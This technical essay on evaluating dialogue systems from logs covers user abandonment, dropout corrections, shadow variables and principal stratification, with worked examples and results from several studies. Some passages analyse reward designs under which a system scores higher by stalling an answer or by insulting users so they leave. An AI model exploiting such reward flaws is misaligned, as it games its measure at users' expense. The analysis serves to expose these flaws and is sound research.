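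Finally, ENIGMA multiplies each session's reward by its ratio, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the ratios. Without this division, the estimates did not approach the true scores. It is the same division that weighted importance sampling uses, so it can also hide that a log contains almost no sessions like the target policy's.

This procedure avoids multiplying long chains of ratios but estimates the same quantity. The situation at the last turn includes everything earlier in the session, and only one sequence of messages leads there. The exact ζ for a complete session is therefore the importance weight, with an average over the logging systems in the denominator if there were several. ENIGMA's advantage comes from the language model, which lets it learn from conversations that resemble the target policy's without matching them word for word. Jiang and colleagues accept that no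 method can give accurate estimates when the true ratios are very large, so they collected their logs from systems similar to the ones they evaluated.

### The two experiments

The first experiment used 24 versions of a flight-booking agent, trained on between 5,000 and about 400,000 example conversations, with some of the training settings varied. Twenty people each talked with every agent five times, giving 100 scored conversations per agent. ENIGMA estimated each agent's scores from the conversations with the other 23. In the second experiment, it did the same for 29 chat systems, estimating ten human ratings that included fluency and interest.

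The main competing method was self-play. In the flight task, a simulated customer was trained to talk to the agent, and in the chat task, two copies of a system talked to each other. The table gives the average correlation between estimated and human scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| | ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, all 24 agents | 0.96 | 0.73 |
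| Flights, only the better agents | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Chat, full log | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Chat, half of the log | 0.91 | not tested |
| Chat, a tenth of the log | 0.73 | not tested |
| Chat, near-identical conversations removed | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The last row is the most informative for a team with a new system. Many of the chat systems differed only slightly in how they chose their words, so the log often contained almost exactly what the target system would have written. When Jiang and colleagues removed conversations in which the target's reply was within 15 edits of the logged reply at every turn, ENIGMA's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65. Its rank correlation, which measures only whether the systems are in the right order, fell from 0.92 to 0.52. The test removed individual conversations rather than whole systems, so the log still contained other conversations with systems very similar to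 the target.

They did not repeat the test on the flight agents, which mostly repeat a few set phrases. Removing the overlaps would have deleted most of the conversations about cancelling a flight, and ENIGMA could not have given a reasonable estimate. They also cite a 2017 metric by Lowe and colleagues with the same weakness. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.37 when the log included the target system and 0.13 when it did not, compared with 0.27 for dialogue length alone.

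In the chat experiment, ENIGMA's errors were largest for the best and worst systems, probably because the log contained few conversations as good or as bad as theirs. The correlation can still be high even if the estimates for the best systems are too low. This is a problem for a team that hopes its new version is better than anything it has logged.

### Testers who are not free to leave

ENIGMA's treatment of endings is sound in theory, but these experiments provide little evidence about users who leave early. The chat logs came from *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), in which paid crowdworkers talked with each system for six turns and then answered questions about it. Every session had the same fixed length, so padding had no differences in length to correct.

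The flight task uses a dataset called AirDialogue. In its booking task, according to *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), a customer has 12 requirements for a trip and the agent has a table of 30 flights. At the end, the agent must either book a flight or report that none is suitable. The testers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were PhD students. They received a customer's requirements, instructions to speak to all the agents in a similar tone, and ready-made replies that they could use or ignore. Their sessions could differ in length, but the students did not need the flights themselves and had presumably agreed to finish the task.

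Paid or invited testers can show whether a system solves a problem and how many turns it takes, but they are poor evidence about voluntary abandonment because the problem is not theirs and they have a reason to finish. Their instructions may also directly affect session length. *SpokenWOZ* (2023), a dataset of spoken conversations about travel, told its participants to solve their problem in as few turns as possible.

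Such trials can even give the wrong idea of how length relates to quality. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) compared four systems that handle bookings and enquiries, using paid users with assigned goals and a simulated user. The best system succeeded in 91% of its sessions with paid users and averaged 14.5 turns with the simulated user. The worst succeeded in 55% and averaged 31.3 turns. Fewer turns correlated almost perfectly with better human ratings, although four systems is a small sample.

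Someone with a real hotel to book might give up on the worst system after five turns and phone the hotel. That system's sessions would then be short, and an evaluator who had learned from the trial that short sessions are good would count its failures as successes.

### Two other estimators

Lubis and colleagues also estimate value from logs. They train a model, called a critic, to predict a conversation's final result from any point in it. Its prediction at each turn should match the reward for that turn plus its prediction for the next turn. Nothing follows the last turn, so the prediction there should match the final reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

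They trained critics on conversations between people, one of whom played the system. The critics' estimates correlated at 0.76 with the success rates that paid users reported, while the usual test, which combines recorded user messages with the new system's replies, correlated at −0.46. However, the critics' scores differed much less than the success rates did. On a scale of 100, the critics scored the best system at 52.5 and the worst at 49.0, when their success rates with paid users were 91% and 55%. A related method worked less well for Jiang and colleagues on two of their flight agents. Its estimates stayed at zero, and they consider such methods unsuitable when the only reward comes at the end.

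Li, Li and Wu estimate how many times per session, on average, a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The policy's value is the sum of each count times its reward. The counts add up to the expected session length, so a policy that prolongs sessions has a larger total, and padding is unnecessary. As in ENIGMA, they use one function to estimate the ratio between the target policy's counts and the logging policy's, and another to detect violations of a balance condition.

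They are mainly concerned with recordings that stop after a fixed number of steps, H, before the session is over. Padding such a recording with zeros treats it as if the session had ended there. They prove that, if very long sessions are rare enough, the error from cutting recordings short shrinks exponentially as H grows.

Their experiment simulated a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, with 15,000 to 50,000 logged trips and limits of 20 to 200 steps. The error fell at first as the limit rose, then changed little. This problem is much easier than dialogue because the simulation has only 2,000 possible situations, and a log of that size contains many examples of the common ones. A trip also ends only when the taxi delivers its passenger, so passengers cannot leave early as users of a dialogue system can.

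### How the risk of losing a user changes the best policy

When a user's departure is permanent, it affects how a system should behave as well as how to score it. In *Learning with Abandonment*, Johari and Schmit (2018) consider a company that earns more by asking more of its users but may drive them away. For example, a news site gains from each extra email it sends until the reader unsubscribes for good.

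In this model, each user has a hidden threshold θ. At every step the company chooses a level x. If x is above θ, the user leaves and the company earns nothing at that step or later. Otherwise the user stays and the company earns r(x), which normally increases with x. F(x) is the share of users whose threshold is below x, and the company discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step.

Johari and Schmit prove that the best policy is constant, although it seems natural to start low and raise x for as long as the user stays. The company should find the x that maximises r(x) × (1 − F(x)) and use it at every step.

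They suppose that the best policy uses a level y at one step and a higher level z at the next, and compare this with using z at both steps. A user whose threshold is below y leaves immediately either way, so the choice matters only for users with thresholds of at least y. At the second step the company knows that the user is one of these, and by assumption z is then the best choice. But the company can apply the same reasoning at the first step, since its choice there affects only these users. So z was already the best choice at the first step, and starting at y gained nothing.

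For example, let thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1, with r(x) = x and γ = 0.9. If nobody left, the company would choose x = 1. When users can leave, the best constant x is 0.5, which maximizes x × (1 − x). Half of the users leave at the first step, the other half stay forever, and the expected total is 2.5 per user. Starting at 0.3 and moving to 0.5 at the next step yields 2.46. The lower start earns something from users with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 before they leave, but it earns less from users with thresholds above 0.5.

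If each user's threshold changes at random from one step to the next, the best level is still constant but lower, because each step brings a new risk that the user will leave. In this example, the best level falls to about 0.24, or to about 0.09 with γ = 0.99.

The result also depends on users leaving the first time a company goes too far. Johari and Schmit consider a version in which an annoyed user sometimes stays, so the company learns that it has crossed the threshold and can adjust. The best policy searches for the user's threshold for a while, then settles on a level before finding the threshold exactly, because searching further is too risky. The company should start more cautiously than under the constant policy if annoyed users usually leave and it gives future rewards a lot of weight, and more boldly if they usually stay.

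In *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021) give each user a budget of patience that runs out after several bad experiences. A constant level is no longer best in this model either, because the company can learn about a user's threshold and use that knowledge while some patience remains. For example, a user who accepts 0.3 and objects to 0.6 has a threshold between the two.

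In dialogue, x might be the number of details that a booking assistant asks for in one message. Under the model, even a policy that loses half of its users at the first turn can be the best one available, because the only penalty for losing a user is the lost reward.

The best policy also produces a poor log for evaluating other systems. If every user faces a level of 0.5, the log shows that half of them have thresholds below 0.5, but not how many would have stayed at 0.3, which an evaluator would need to know to judge a gentler system.

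The model fits a cancelled subscription better than the end of a chat, because a user who gets a quick answer today may come back tomorrow. Giving zero reward after a session ends leaves out these return visits, unless the evaluator treats all of a user's sessions as one process.

### Whether each turn earns or costs something

When the only reward comes at the end of a session, an extra turn does not itself add to the score. Some evaluators would prefer to score every turn, for example by the user's reaction to it. If the end of the session is treated as an absorbing state, with zero reward afterward, the choice of zero point on that scale can determine which system scores higher.

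If users rate each turn from 1 to 5 stars, a conversation that settles the matter in one five-star turn totals 5, and a conversation of six one-star turns totals 6. If the same ratings run from −2 to +2, the totals are 2 and −12. The users' opinions are identical, but on the first scale even the worst turn scores higher than the zero counted after the conversation ends.

Adding a constant c to the reward for every turn raises a system's value by c times its expected session length. If all sessions had the same length, every system would gain equally and the ranking would stay the same. In the example with 200 users, A averages 1.4 turns and B 1.6, so their values become 0.70 + 1.4c and 0.58 + 1.6c. B ranks higher when c is above 0.6, and also in the extreme case where length is the whole reward.

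A positive reward per turn can also favor withholding an answer. Suppose a system receives a reward of c for each turn and 1 for solving the problem, after which the user leaves. Solving the problem now gives a total of 1 + c. If the system stalls for one turn and solves it at the next, and the user waits with probability q, the average total is c + q(1 + c). This is more than 1 + c whenever c is greater than (1 − q)/q. When 90% of users would wait, a reward of 0.12 per turn is enough.

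A negative reward per turn has the opposite effect. In the taxi simulation, the reward for each step is −1 with a passenger on board and −2 without, which encourages short trips. This is harmless because the trip cannot end before the passenger arrives, but a conversation can end at any time. If the reward is −1 for each turn and 0 for a solution, A scores −1.4 and B scores −1.6, while a bot that makes every user leave after one reply by insulting them scores −1, which is higher than both.

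A reward for solving the problem reduces this danger but does not remove it. If a solution adds 1 to the total reward and each turn subtracts 0.1, a system with only a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on the next turn, and no better chance on later turns, gets the highest expected reward by making the user leave.

### Putting a price on abandonment

Evaluators can try to correct for this by subtracting a penalty when a user abandons a session. The result of the evaluation may then depend on the size of the penalty, and evaluators cannot find the right size in the logs.

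The size of the penalty doesn't affect which system scores higher if every unsolved session gets the same penalty and nothing else but the number solved affects the score. With 100 users and a penalty of k, the score is the number solved minus k times the number unsolved, so A, which solves more problems, scores higher than B at any k.

The size of the penalty matters when some failures are penalized more than others. Suppose system C solves 75 problems in 100 and loses the other 25 users after one turn, while A solves 70, loses 10 users after one turn and fails another 20 at turn 2. If each user lost after one turn carries a penalty of k and other failures carry none, C scores 75 − 25k and A scores 70 − 10k. The scores are equal when k is one third, so a team would launch C if it set k at 0.3 but keep A if it set k at 0.4.

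One could equally argue that the late failures are worse, because those users went through two turns without success. With a penalty of m for each late failure and none for early departures, A scores 70 − 20m and B scores 58 − 12m, so B scores higher if m is above 1.5.

Defenders of the penalty can reply that it makes explicit a value judgement that every evaluation has to make. Setting the penalty to zero is also a judgement, because it treats driving a user away after one turn as no worse than keeping them for two and failing. Leaving those users out of the comparison is a judgement too. When the number is explicit, readers who disagree can substitute their own. A team can also report the break-even point by saying that C is the better system if losing a user early is less than a third as bad as solving a problem is good.

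This is a good reply as long as the evaluator knows which users abandoned the session, but logs rarely show this. If a team applies the penalty to every one-turn session, it penalizes 60 of A's users, 50 of whom got their answer, and 40 of B's. The scores become 70 − 60k for A and 58 − 40k for B. When k is above 0.6, B scores higher because A loses points for solving problems quickly.

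## The view that leaving hides the outcome

A user who leaves after the first turn provides no evidence about the second reply, so scoring the rest of that session as zero counts an unknown outcome as a failure. This is a problem when an evaluator wants to know how good the system's replies are. Counting only what users got before they left suits predicting a live system's results.

This objection is strongest when people leave for reasons that have little to do with the replies. Suppose a company logs an assistant's conversations during a free trial, when many visitors are only curious and soon leave, and then plans to give the assistant to employees who have to finish their tasks. An estimate that counts every departure as a failure would reflect the habits of the trial's visitors as well as the quality of the assistant. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu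 and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead to estimate the target policy's value "assuming the trajectories were not subject to missingness", which here means the value if nobody left before getting what they came for.

In the example with 200 users, 10 people left system A after turn 1 with their problems unsolved, and 30 left system B. Among those who continued, A solved 50% of the problems at turn 2 and B solved 80%. If the people who left would have succeeded at the same rates, A gains 5 solutions and B gains 24. The scores become 75 for A and 82 for B, which makes B the better system, but only if we assume outcomes for second turns that never took place.

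The earlier formula for the value of a session gives the same result if the hazard of ending, h(t), gives way to the hazard of completion alone, c(t):

V(t) = r(t) + (1 − c(t)) × V(t+1)

At turn 1, c is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so V(1) is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for A and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 for B.

An A/B test could not confirm these values, because B's users would still leave and B would still score 58. The closest direct check is a trial with participants who have agreed to finish their conversations, like the PhD students who tested ENIGMA's flight agents. This check works only if the testers' conversations resemble those that the users who left would have had.

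The statistical approach comes from medicine. *Q-learning with censored data* (Goldberg and Kosorok, 2012) presents a method for learning the best sequence of treatments from trials in which the number of treatments varies and some patients drop out. In advanced lung cancer, for example, patients receive between one and three lines of treatment. Zhao and colleagues (2011) had handled dropout for a fixed number of stages, and Goldberg and Kosorok extended the approach to a flexible number. They treat death as the true end of a patient's sequence and dropout as a break in the record, and they give extra weight to patients with complete records to compensate for the incomplete ones. They assume that dropout is unrelated to a patient's condition or survival time. In dialogue, this would mean that people leave at random, regardless of what the system writes.

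### Ignorable and nonignorable dropout

Wang and colleagues allow dropout to depend on what happens. In dialogue terms, let s be the conversation up to the user's latest message, a the system's reply, r the reward for that reply, and s′ the conversation after the user's next message. If the user reads the reply and leaves without responding, the log contains s and a but not r or s′. All later turns are missing too, a pattern statisticians call monotone missingness.

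Let η be 1 if the log contains the user's response and 0 if it does not. Dropout is ignorable if, for users who have stayed until this point,

P(η = 1 | history, a, r, s′) = P(η = 1 | history, a)

where the history is everything recorded up to the reply. Once the evaluator knows the history and the reply, the unseen outcome provides no further information about who leaves. If the two sides differ, dropout is nonignorable. The usual terms in statistics are "missing at random" and "missing not at random".

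Suppose many users of a support bot leave without reading the reply whenever it fills more than one screen. Who leaves depends on the reply's length, which the log records, and not on whether the advice would have worked, so this dropout is ignorable. Now suppose the bot suggests restarting a router. Users whose connection comes back leave, and the others write again to complain. Two sessions can be identical until one user leaves, differing only in whether the restart worked. The log does not record that outcome, so this dropout is nonignorable.

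Wang and colleagues stress that an evaluator cannot tell from the observed data which kind of dropout is present. The evaluator has to argue for one kind from knowledge of the setting. The distinction disappears only if the conversation and the reply fully determine what happens next, because the unseen outcome then adds no information.

The scores of 75 and 82 are based on the assumption that dropout is ignorable, since each system's users who left with unsolved problems are assigned the success rate of its users who stayed. If the users who left B had harder problems than its other users, 82 is too high.

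### Correcting for missing responses

The dropout propensity, λ(s, a, r, s′), is the probability that a user who is still present leaves at this point, given the conversation, the reply and the outcome, whether or not that outcome is observed. Unlike the hazard of ending, it includes only departures that prevent an outcome from being observed.

To estimate a policy's value, Wang and colleagues use a function Q(s, a), the expected total reward from giving reply a in conversation s and following the target policy afterwards. If Q is correct, then for every conversation and reply the quantity

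r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

averages zero. Here γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the average of Q over the replies the target policy might give next. With complete data, an evaluator can look for the Q that makes these errors average out.

The simplest way to handle dropout is to use only the turns with a logged response, which gives the complete-case estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that this estimate is consistent under ignorable dropout, meaning it approaches the true value as the log grows, but that it can be biased under nonignorable dropout.

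Suppose 100 users in the same situation receive the same advice, and it helps 60 of them. If half of those it helped and half of the others leave without responding, the log contains 30 users it helped and 20 it did not, so the share helped is still 60%. If 75% of those it helped leave without responding, but only 25% of the others do, the log contains 15 users it helped and 30 it did not, so the advice appears to have helped only a third. In the first case the log loses data, but the users who respond are a representative sample of everyone in that situation. Some situations may become rarer in the log than others, but this does not bias Q, which describes each situation separately.

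Weighting each logged response by 1/(1 − λ), the inverse of the probability that the log would contain it, corrects the estimate. In the second case, each of the 15 responses from users whom the advice helped has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, so together they represent 60 people. Each of the other 30 has a weight of 1/0.75, or about 1.33, so together they represent 40, and the estimate returns to 60%.

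The equation for Q connects each turn only with the next, so each turn needs only one of these weights, and they do not multiply over a session as importance weights do. For this to work, s has to contain everything from earlier turns that affects what happens next.

The same approach covers users who leave after sending a message but before seeing the reply. Wang and colleagues show that no correction is necessary if such departures depend only on the conversation so far, as they do when someone closes the window before the reply appears. If the reply appears word by word, however, the user may have read enough to dislike it and leave for that reason.

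### Finding the weights with a shadow variable

The evaluator in the router example does not know that 75% of the successes and 25% of the failures left silently. The log shows 15 successes, 30 failures and 55 people who never responded. It is consistent with any mix of successes and failures among those 55, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 70%. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that this problem can remain even if the evaluator knows the mathematical form of both the dropout propensity and the outcomes.

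Their solution requires a shadow variable, Z, which the log contains for every user, including those who left. It has to meet two conditions:

- Among users who responded, Z is related to the outcome, given the conversation and the reply.
- Given the conversation, the reply and the outcome, Z is unrelated to whether the user leaves.

They illustrate this with a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers' assessments were missing. Whether a teacher returned the form might depend on the teacher's opinion of the child. Once that opinion and the other recorded facts are known, it is unlikely to depend on a separate report from the parent. The parent's report is also likely to agree with the teacher's, so it can serve as a shadow variable.

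For the router bot, let Z be whether the user described the fault precisely. This is true of 80% of the users the advice helped and 30% of the others. The log then looks like this.

| | Precise description | Vague description |
|---|---|---|
| Responded: advice helped | 12 | 3 |
| Responded: advice did not help | 9 | 21 |
| Left without responding | 39 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Let u be the weight for a success and v the weight for a failure. By the second condition, these weights are the same in both columns, and in each column the weighted responses must add up to the total number of users:

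12u + 9v = 60

3u + 21v = 40

The only solution is u = 4 and v = 4/3, which are the correct weights. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle on a larger scale. In one version, they assume a complete formula for the dropout propensity. In a more flexible, semi-parametric version, they assume a formula only for the effect of the unseen outcome. They sort Z into bins and obtain one equation per bin.

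A bad shadow variable can make the estimate worse than no correction. Suppose that 40% of the users with precise descriptions respond and 50% of the others do, whether or not the advice helped. An evaluator who used only the responses would estimate that the advice helped 57% of users, close to the true 60%. One who solved the two equations anyway would get 68%, and would see no sign of the error because both estimated response probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis to see how much the result changes with the choice of shadow variable.

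### The correction in a simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated sequences with two measurements and two possible actions at each step. The logging policy chose actions at random, and the target policy chose them based on the sum of the measurements. Nobody dropped out in the first two steps. After that, a higher reward made dropout more likely, as it would if satisfied users tended to leave. Under nonignorable dropout, the chance of leaving depended on the reward that would go missing if the user left, while under ignorable dropout it depended on the previous reward, which was already in the log.

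The results below come from 250 simulated logs, each with 1,000 sequences of up to 10 steps. A valid 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of the logs.

| Dropout | Estimate | Average error | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uncorrected | −0.04 | 96.8% |
| Ignorable | Uncorrected | −0.03 | 94.4% |
| Ignorable | Corrected | −0.03 | 95.6% |
| Nonignorable | Uncorrected | −0.61 | 82.0% |
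| Nonignorable | Corrected, full formula | −0.02 | 94.0% |
| Nonignorable | Corrected, semi-parametric | 0.00 | 93.2% |

The uncorrected estimate was too low because the best outcomes were the most likely to be missing. When dropout depended half as strongly on the reward, the average error fell by about half, to −0.31.

The uncorrected intervals were less reliable with a larger log. With 500 sequences, 90.4% of the intervals contained the true value, but with 1,000 only 82.0% did, because the intervals became narrower while the bias stayed the same. A company with millions of conversations could therefore be very confident in a wrong answer. The correction reduced precision only slightly, raising the spread of the estimates from 0.59 to 0.60.

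The test conditions favored the method because Wang and colleagues designed the simulation to include a valid shadow variable. The version with a full formula also used the same formula that generated the dropout.

### Patients who leave hospital early

The real data come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Wang and colleagues followed patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for up to 48 hours in four-hour steps. At each step, doctors could give intravenous fluids only, drugs that raise blood pressure, or neither. About 72% of the records were incomplete because the patient had died or left intensive care. The analysis excluded the few patients who died and focused on early discharge.

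Doctors discharge patients who are doing well, so the missing outcomes are probably better than the recorded ones. Dialogue data would have the same pattern if satisfied users tended to leave without saying anything. Wang and colleagues use the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness as the shadow variable, arguing that it helps to predict current health but doesn't help to predict discharge once current health is known.

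The analysis covered one policy that imitated the doctors' decisions and three that different learning algorithms had produced. The correction raised all four estimated values, as expected, but only by 0.02 to 0.11, while the standard errors were between 0.33 and 0.61. The true values are unknown, so this analysis cannot show whether the corrected estimates are more accurate.

In a second analysis, Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete records and deleted the ends of some of them, using their own rule that made healthier patients more likely to leave. The chance of leaving in a four-hour step ranged from 1% for patients with none of the signs of recovery to 31% for those with all of them.

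| Policy | Complete records | After deletion, uncorrected | After deletion, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of doctors | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Learned, DQN | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Learned, Dueling DQN | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Learned, BCQ | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

The uncorrected estimates are between 0.57 and 0.72 too low, and the corrected ones are within 0.09 of the values from complete records. This is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold. It is weaker evidence for cases where the assumptions may fail, because the fitted dropout model used the same signs of recovery as the rule that deleted the data.

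The uncorrected estimates also rank the four policies correctly, because the bias lowers them all by similar amounts. An evaluator who only had to choose a policy would not have needed the correction. In dialogue, the bias may vary more across target policies. If users tend to leave after a good direct answer but reply after a good clarifying question, the log will understate the value of direct answers and of any system that gives more of them.

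The exclusion of deaths matters for dialogue too. Hospital records show who died and who went home, but a chat log ends the same way after a perfect answer as after a useless one. If both very satisfied and very dissatisfied users tend to leave, the probability of leaving is high at both ends of the reward scale. A dropout model cannot describe this if it assumes that the probability only rises or only falls with the reward.

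### Looking for a shadow variable in a conversation

No published study seems to use this method to evaluate a dialogue system whose users leave early. ENIGMA, which Jiang and colleagues built for dialogue, does not treat departures as missing data. The closest work deals with missing ratings for conversations that were logged in full.

Users give feedback on some kinds of replies more often than others, so a missing signal does not mean that the reply was bad. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in live use, found that users often skip the thumbs-up button after an early clarifying question and press it after the final concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that people who ask factual questions often copy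 an answer they like, but that people in open conversation rarely copy anything, whether or not they are satisfied.

The closest equivalent of the previous consciousness score is the user's mood in earlier messages. Mood probably predicts whether the next reply will satisfy the user, but an irritable user may also leave sooner after an equally good reply, which violates the second condition. Copying has a similar weakness, because someone who copies a piece of code is probably satisfied with it but is also likely to leave the conversation to run it.

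*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs with Rewards Missing Not at Random* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the next state as the shadow variable, which in dialogue would include the user's next message. The method uses turns with known rewards to learn a function that scores each possible next state so that the scores average to the true reward. Suppose users reply "thanks" 80% of the time when the advice helped and 30% of the time when it did not. Scoring "thanks" as 1.4 and any other message as −0.6 gives an average of 1 when the advice helped and 0 when it did not. The evaluator can then use these scores wherever a rating is missing.

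In simulations with between 20% and 80% of rewards missing, this method had the lowest error of five, including an adaptation of Wang and colleagues' weighting. When the researchers hid some of the rewards in data on 13,943 sepsis patients, it also came closest to the full-data values. However, it requires the next state to be in the log, so it could help with users who carry on without rating a reply, but not with users who leave, because they send no next message.

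Automated assessment avoids that problem because a language model can judge a conversation from its transcript whether or not the user responds. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, tried this on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Human annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5. To simulate missing ratings, the researchers had language models play customers with various personalities and estimate how likely each was to leave a rating, then hid some of the ratings based on those estimates.

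They calculate the lowest and highest average ratings that fit the data, rather than requiring the assessment to determine the average exactly. Without the assessment, each missing rating could be anything from 1 to 5, and the range between the two averages was 2.05 points wide on average. With the assessment, the range shrank to 0.23 points, and its midpoint was typically within 0.06 of the true average.

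Chen and colleagues found that the quality of the assessments depended on how they phrased the request to the model. When they asked it to play the particular customer, its assessments could be more closely related to the rating, but they were also more likely to reflect traits that influence who leaves a rating. The best assessments came from asking the model to act as a neutral auditor and answer a narrow factual question, such as whether the conversation had resolved the issue. Among dialogues with the same true rating, the average probability that the customer left a rating differed by less than 0.045 between assessments, so the second condition nearly held. They also show how to widen the range to allow for a violation of a chosen size.

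This is encouraging for missing ratings, but the customers' decisions to respond were simulated, and real customers may behave differently. Missing turns are a harder problem. An auditor can judge whether a complete conversation resolved the issue, but if the user left after one reply, it can judge only whether the advice seems sensible, not whether it worked. If the judgment depends only on text already in s and a, it adds nothing to them, and the first condition fails. The judgment can be useful only if the evaluator describes conversations in less detail than the auditor does.

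Information from outside the conversation is more promising. An internet provider could check whether a customer's router reconnected, even if the customer never wrote again. Given whether the customer considered the problem solved, the router's status probably has little further influence on whether they left. But such a record is close to being the outcome itself, so it may be simpler to use it as the reward.

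### Conversations have too many dimensions

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit states with many dimensions. It builds Q from a fixed set of simple curves, called basis functions. In the simulation, two measurements required 36 of them. For the 14 measurements in the hospital data, the researchers used only four functions each and left out interactions, for a total of 56. Text is often represented as a list of several hundred numbers. At four functions per number, a list of 768 would need 3,072, still without interactions.

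The method also estimates separate coefficients for each action. The hospital data had three actions, but nearly every free-text reply in a chat log is unique, so an evaluator would have to group replies into types, as Ozolcer and Bae did with their health coach.

A neural network could replace the basis functions. Wang and colleagues describe how to use the same weights in fitted Q evaluation, a standard method that works with any model for Q. However, their proof that the confidence intervals are valid applies only to the version with basis functions, and a more flexible Q does not simplify the dropout propensity. In the hospital analysis, the recorded part of the dropout model consisted of three yes-or-no facts: whether oxygen needs, heart rate and breathing rate were within certain limits. Three such facts are unlikely to explain why people leave conversations.

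Reducing a conversation to a few facts can itself make dropout nonignorable. Suppose people leave because of one rude phrase in a reply. The full transcript contains that phrase, so dropout is ignorable given the transcript. If the evaluator's summary contains only the topic, the turn number and the length of the reply, it omits the cause, and dropout is no longer ignorable. Wang and colleagues suggest adding relevant history to the state when dropout depends on it, but this increases the number of dimensions again. For dialogue, a flexible model that uses the whole transcript and assumes ignorable dropout may be more realistic than a careful correction based on a crude summary.

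### What it means for a user to have stayed

The weights also work only if every kind of turn has some chance of a logged response. Wang and colleagues assume that this probability has a minimum, and in practice they set a floor of 0.01 to prevent very large weights. The hospital rule easily satisfied the assumption, since even the healthiest patients had a 69% chance of staying for another four hours. In dialogue, the assumption may fail after the best replies. If nobody ever writes back after a bot confirms a refund, there are no responses to weight, even with a shadow variable.

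One could argue that no data are missing when a user leaves because they have finished. After a confirmed refund, there is no next turn to record. A discharged patient, by contrast, still has a heart rate and a state of health, so it makes sense to ask what the hospital's next reading would have been. On this view, completion is the true end of the sequence, like death in the work of Goldberg and Kosorok, and only abandonment counts as missing data.

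The distinction can affect which system scores higher. Suppose an evaluator treats every session that ended after turn 1 as incomplete and gives all of those users the success rate of the users who stayed. System A now scores 50 + 100 × 0.5 = 100, and system B scores 10 + 100 × 0.8 = 90. A is ahead again, but its score includes 25 extra solutions, and B's includes 8, for users whose problem the system had already solved. Removing these gives 75 and 82, but the evaluator has to know which users left satisfied to do so.

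Even for users who abandoned the session, "had the user stayed" can mean several things. A person might stay because they are more patient, because their employer requires it, or because no other help is available, and each reason could lead to a different second turn. The unseen outcome is clearest when it is a fact that doesn't depend on the user writing again, such as whether the router came back on. It is much less clear when it depends on messages nobody wrote, as it does for the 30 people who left system B.

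## The view that only users who would stay with either system can be compared

Missing-data methods assume that a value exists but the log failed to record it. When a user leaves after turn 1, however, they send no second message, so the system gives no second reply whose quality could be recorded. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, makes the same argument about trials that measure patients' quality of life after two years. Rubin argues that the outcomes of patients who die before then are "not missing; they are undefined".

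Statisticians call this problem truncation by death, even when it does not involve death. Rubin's other examples include the final test scores of pupils who drop out of school and the wages of people without a job. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a guide to international rules for clinical trials, makes the same distinction, counting data as missing only if researchers could have collected them but did not.

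Comparing the users who remain does not make the comparison fair, because different kinds of users may remain with each system. In the example with 200 users, 40 of A's users and 60 of B's reached turn 2, where A solved 50% of the problems and B solved 80%. But A had already solved 50 problems at turn 1, and B only 10. The problems that A still faced were probably hard, while B's included many that A would have solved immediately. Random assignment made the two groups of 100 users alike, but different kinds of users left each group after the first reply.

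### Sorting users by what they would do

The proposed solution is to compare the systems only on users who would reach turn 2 with either one. Each system's second reply is then well defined, and both replies go to the same people. *Conditional separable effects* (Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to earlier work by Robins, who was skeptical of it, and its name to a 2002 paper by Frangakis and Rubin, who strongly recommended it.

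Principal stratification sorts users by whether they would stay with system A and whether they would stay with system B, where staying means reaching turn 2. The four possible combinations are the principal strata. A user's stratum does not depend on which system they actually get.

Since each user gets only one system, nobody knows how large the strata are. If 40 of every 100 users would stay with A, 60 would stay with B, and x would stay with both, then 40 − x would stay only with A, 60 − x only with B, and x with neither. None of these numbers can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 40.

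| Of every 100 users | Smallest overlap | Middle case | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay with both | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Would stay with A only | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Would stay with B only | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Would stay with neither | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| A's possible turn-2 success in the first group | nobody to compare | 0–100% | 50% |
| B's possible turn-2 success in the first group | nobody to compare | 40–100% | 70–100% |

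In the middle case, all 20 of A's successes at turn 2 and all 12 of B's failures could come from users who would stay with both systems. A would then solve 100% of these users' problems and B 40%, the opposite of what the raw rates suggest. B is certain to be better for this group only if the group contains more than 32 of every 100 users.

Rubin gives a hypothetical example of such a reversal. In it, 60% of patients survive with a new drug and 40% survive without it. The survivors' average quality of life is 700 with the drug and 750 without, so the drug seems to make life worse. Yet among the 20% of patients who would survive either way, the average is 900 with the drug and 700 without. The survivors' average with the drug is low mainly because the drug also saves a large group of sicker patients, whose average is 600. A dialogue system that persuades frustrated users to continue could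 look worse for the same reason.

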